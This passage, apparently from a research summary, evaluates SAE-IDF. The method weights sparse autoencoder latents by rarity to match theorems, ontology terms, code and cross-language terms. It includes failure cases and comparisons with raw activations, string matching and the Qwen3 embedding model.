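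For example, the Chinese term for "fee" should match "fee for conference", which the raw activations rank 13th. The unweighted SAE code ranks it 40th, because the notation latent supplies 53 percent of the similarity and also fires on the other candidates. With IDF weighting, a latent for "fees and payment structures" supplies 88 percent of the similarity, and the correct match ranks first.

An example with invented counts shows how a minor latent can dominate the cosine like this. Suppose that, out of 200 terms, the notation latent fires in 199, the fee latent in 3, and the other shared latents in 99 each. The weighting multiplies each latent's contribution to the cosine, before normalization, by the square of its IDF.

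| | Share without IDF | IDF | IDF squared | Share with IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation latent | 53% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fee latent | 10% | 3.91 | 15.3 | 90% |
| Other latents | 37% | 0.69 | 0.48 | 10% |

Weighting latents by rarity doesn't help when the wrong candidate has the same rare latents as the correct one. For a Chinese term meaning "has first name", SAE-IDF ranks "has name" above the correct "has first name", while the raw activations rank the correct term first. Both English terms match the query mainly on a latent for "variable names in programming code", and no latent for first names is strong enough to separate them.

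Failures are common on the hard tasks, where the right candidate isn't ranked first for 46 percent of Metamath queries and 34 to 37 percent of queries between languages. In a random sample of failures, the latents behind the wrong matches and those behind the right ones had a similar mix of descriptions, with about 62 percent for concepts and 5 percent generic in each group. Most failures therefore don't seem to come from generic latents that the weighting failed to suppress.

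### Rare in which collection

SAE-IDF calculates document frequency from the items it is matching. For theorems it uses the candidate pool, and for database classes and ontology terms it uses all the items in both systems. It therefore needs all of these items in advance, and the weights change if the set of items changes.

Calculating IDF from 3,000 theorems in Metamath's own library instead lowered the score from 0.661 to 0.588, still far above the raw activations. With 3,000 statements from HOL Light's library, the score hardly changed, going from 0.898 to 0.906.

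Weights based on the Pile did much worse, scoring 0.190 on Metamath and 0.588 on HOL Light. A latent for Metamath's notation could be very rare in general text and still fire in every Metamath statement. If its frequency in the Pile were 0.1 percent, its IDF would be 6.9, but the right weight for telling Metamath statements apart is close to zero. The Pile weights are also based on counts of tokens, while the others are based on counts of whole items, so the choice of text may not explain the entire difference. The choice of weights made little difference for database classes, where the score on NELL to DBpedia was 0.966 with Pile weights and 0.976 with the usual ones.

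When a collection is unusual, public firing frequencies, such as those on Neuronpedia, are therefore a poor substitute for frequencies measured on the collection itself.

### Where the advantage shrinks

The increase on Metamath from 0.210 to 0.661 is the most striking result, but the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B are an unusually weak baseline, and ordinary word matching with TF-IDF scores 0.615. For each task, the table compares SAE-IDF with the best of three string-matching methods, a second language model, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was trained specifically for search.

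| Task | String matching | Llama 3.1 8B, raw | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE-IDF | Gemma 2 9B, SAE-IDF | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.787 | 0.661 | 0.972 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.603 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.975 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.451 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.440 |
| NELL to DBpedia | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.659 | 0.787 | 0.754 | 0.795 |

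With Llama, SAE-IDF improves on the raw activations by 0.141 on Metamath, rather than 0.451. IDF also contributes less, since Llama's latents already score 0.675 on that task without it. On several tasks, removing the average and the top direction from Llama's activations matches or beats SAE-IDF. For example, it scores 0.871 on matching mouse anatomy to human anatomy, while SAE-IDF scores 0.844. The claim that IDF needs learned features is therefore strongest for formal mathematics and table columns, and weak for short terms and class names, where a simple correction to the raw activations often does about as well.

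On computer code, string matching has a slight lead, because programmers who translate a program tend to keep its variable names. IDF lowers the score of Llama's latents on code from 0.448 to 0.442.

Trained search models do far better than SAE-IDF on formal mathematics. Yang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may have memorized the problems, which have been public since 2021. They have no direct evidence, and they concede that Gemma may have been trained on the same statements. They also point out that training a search model requires matched pairs, which SAE-IDF does not need.
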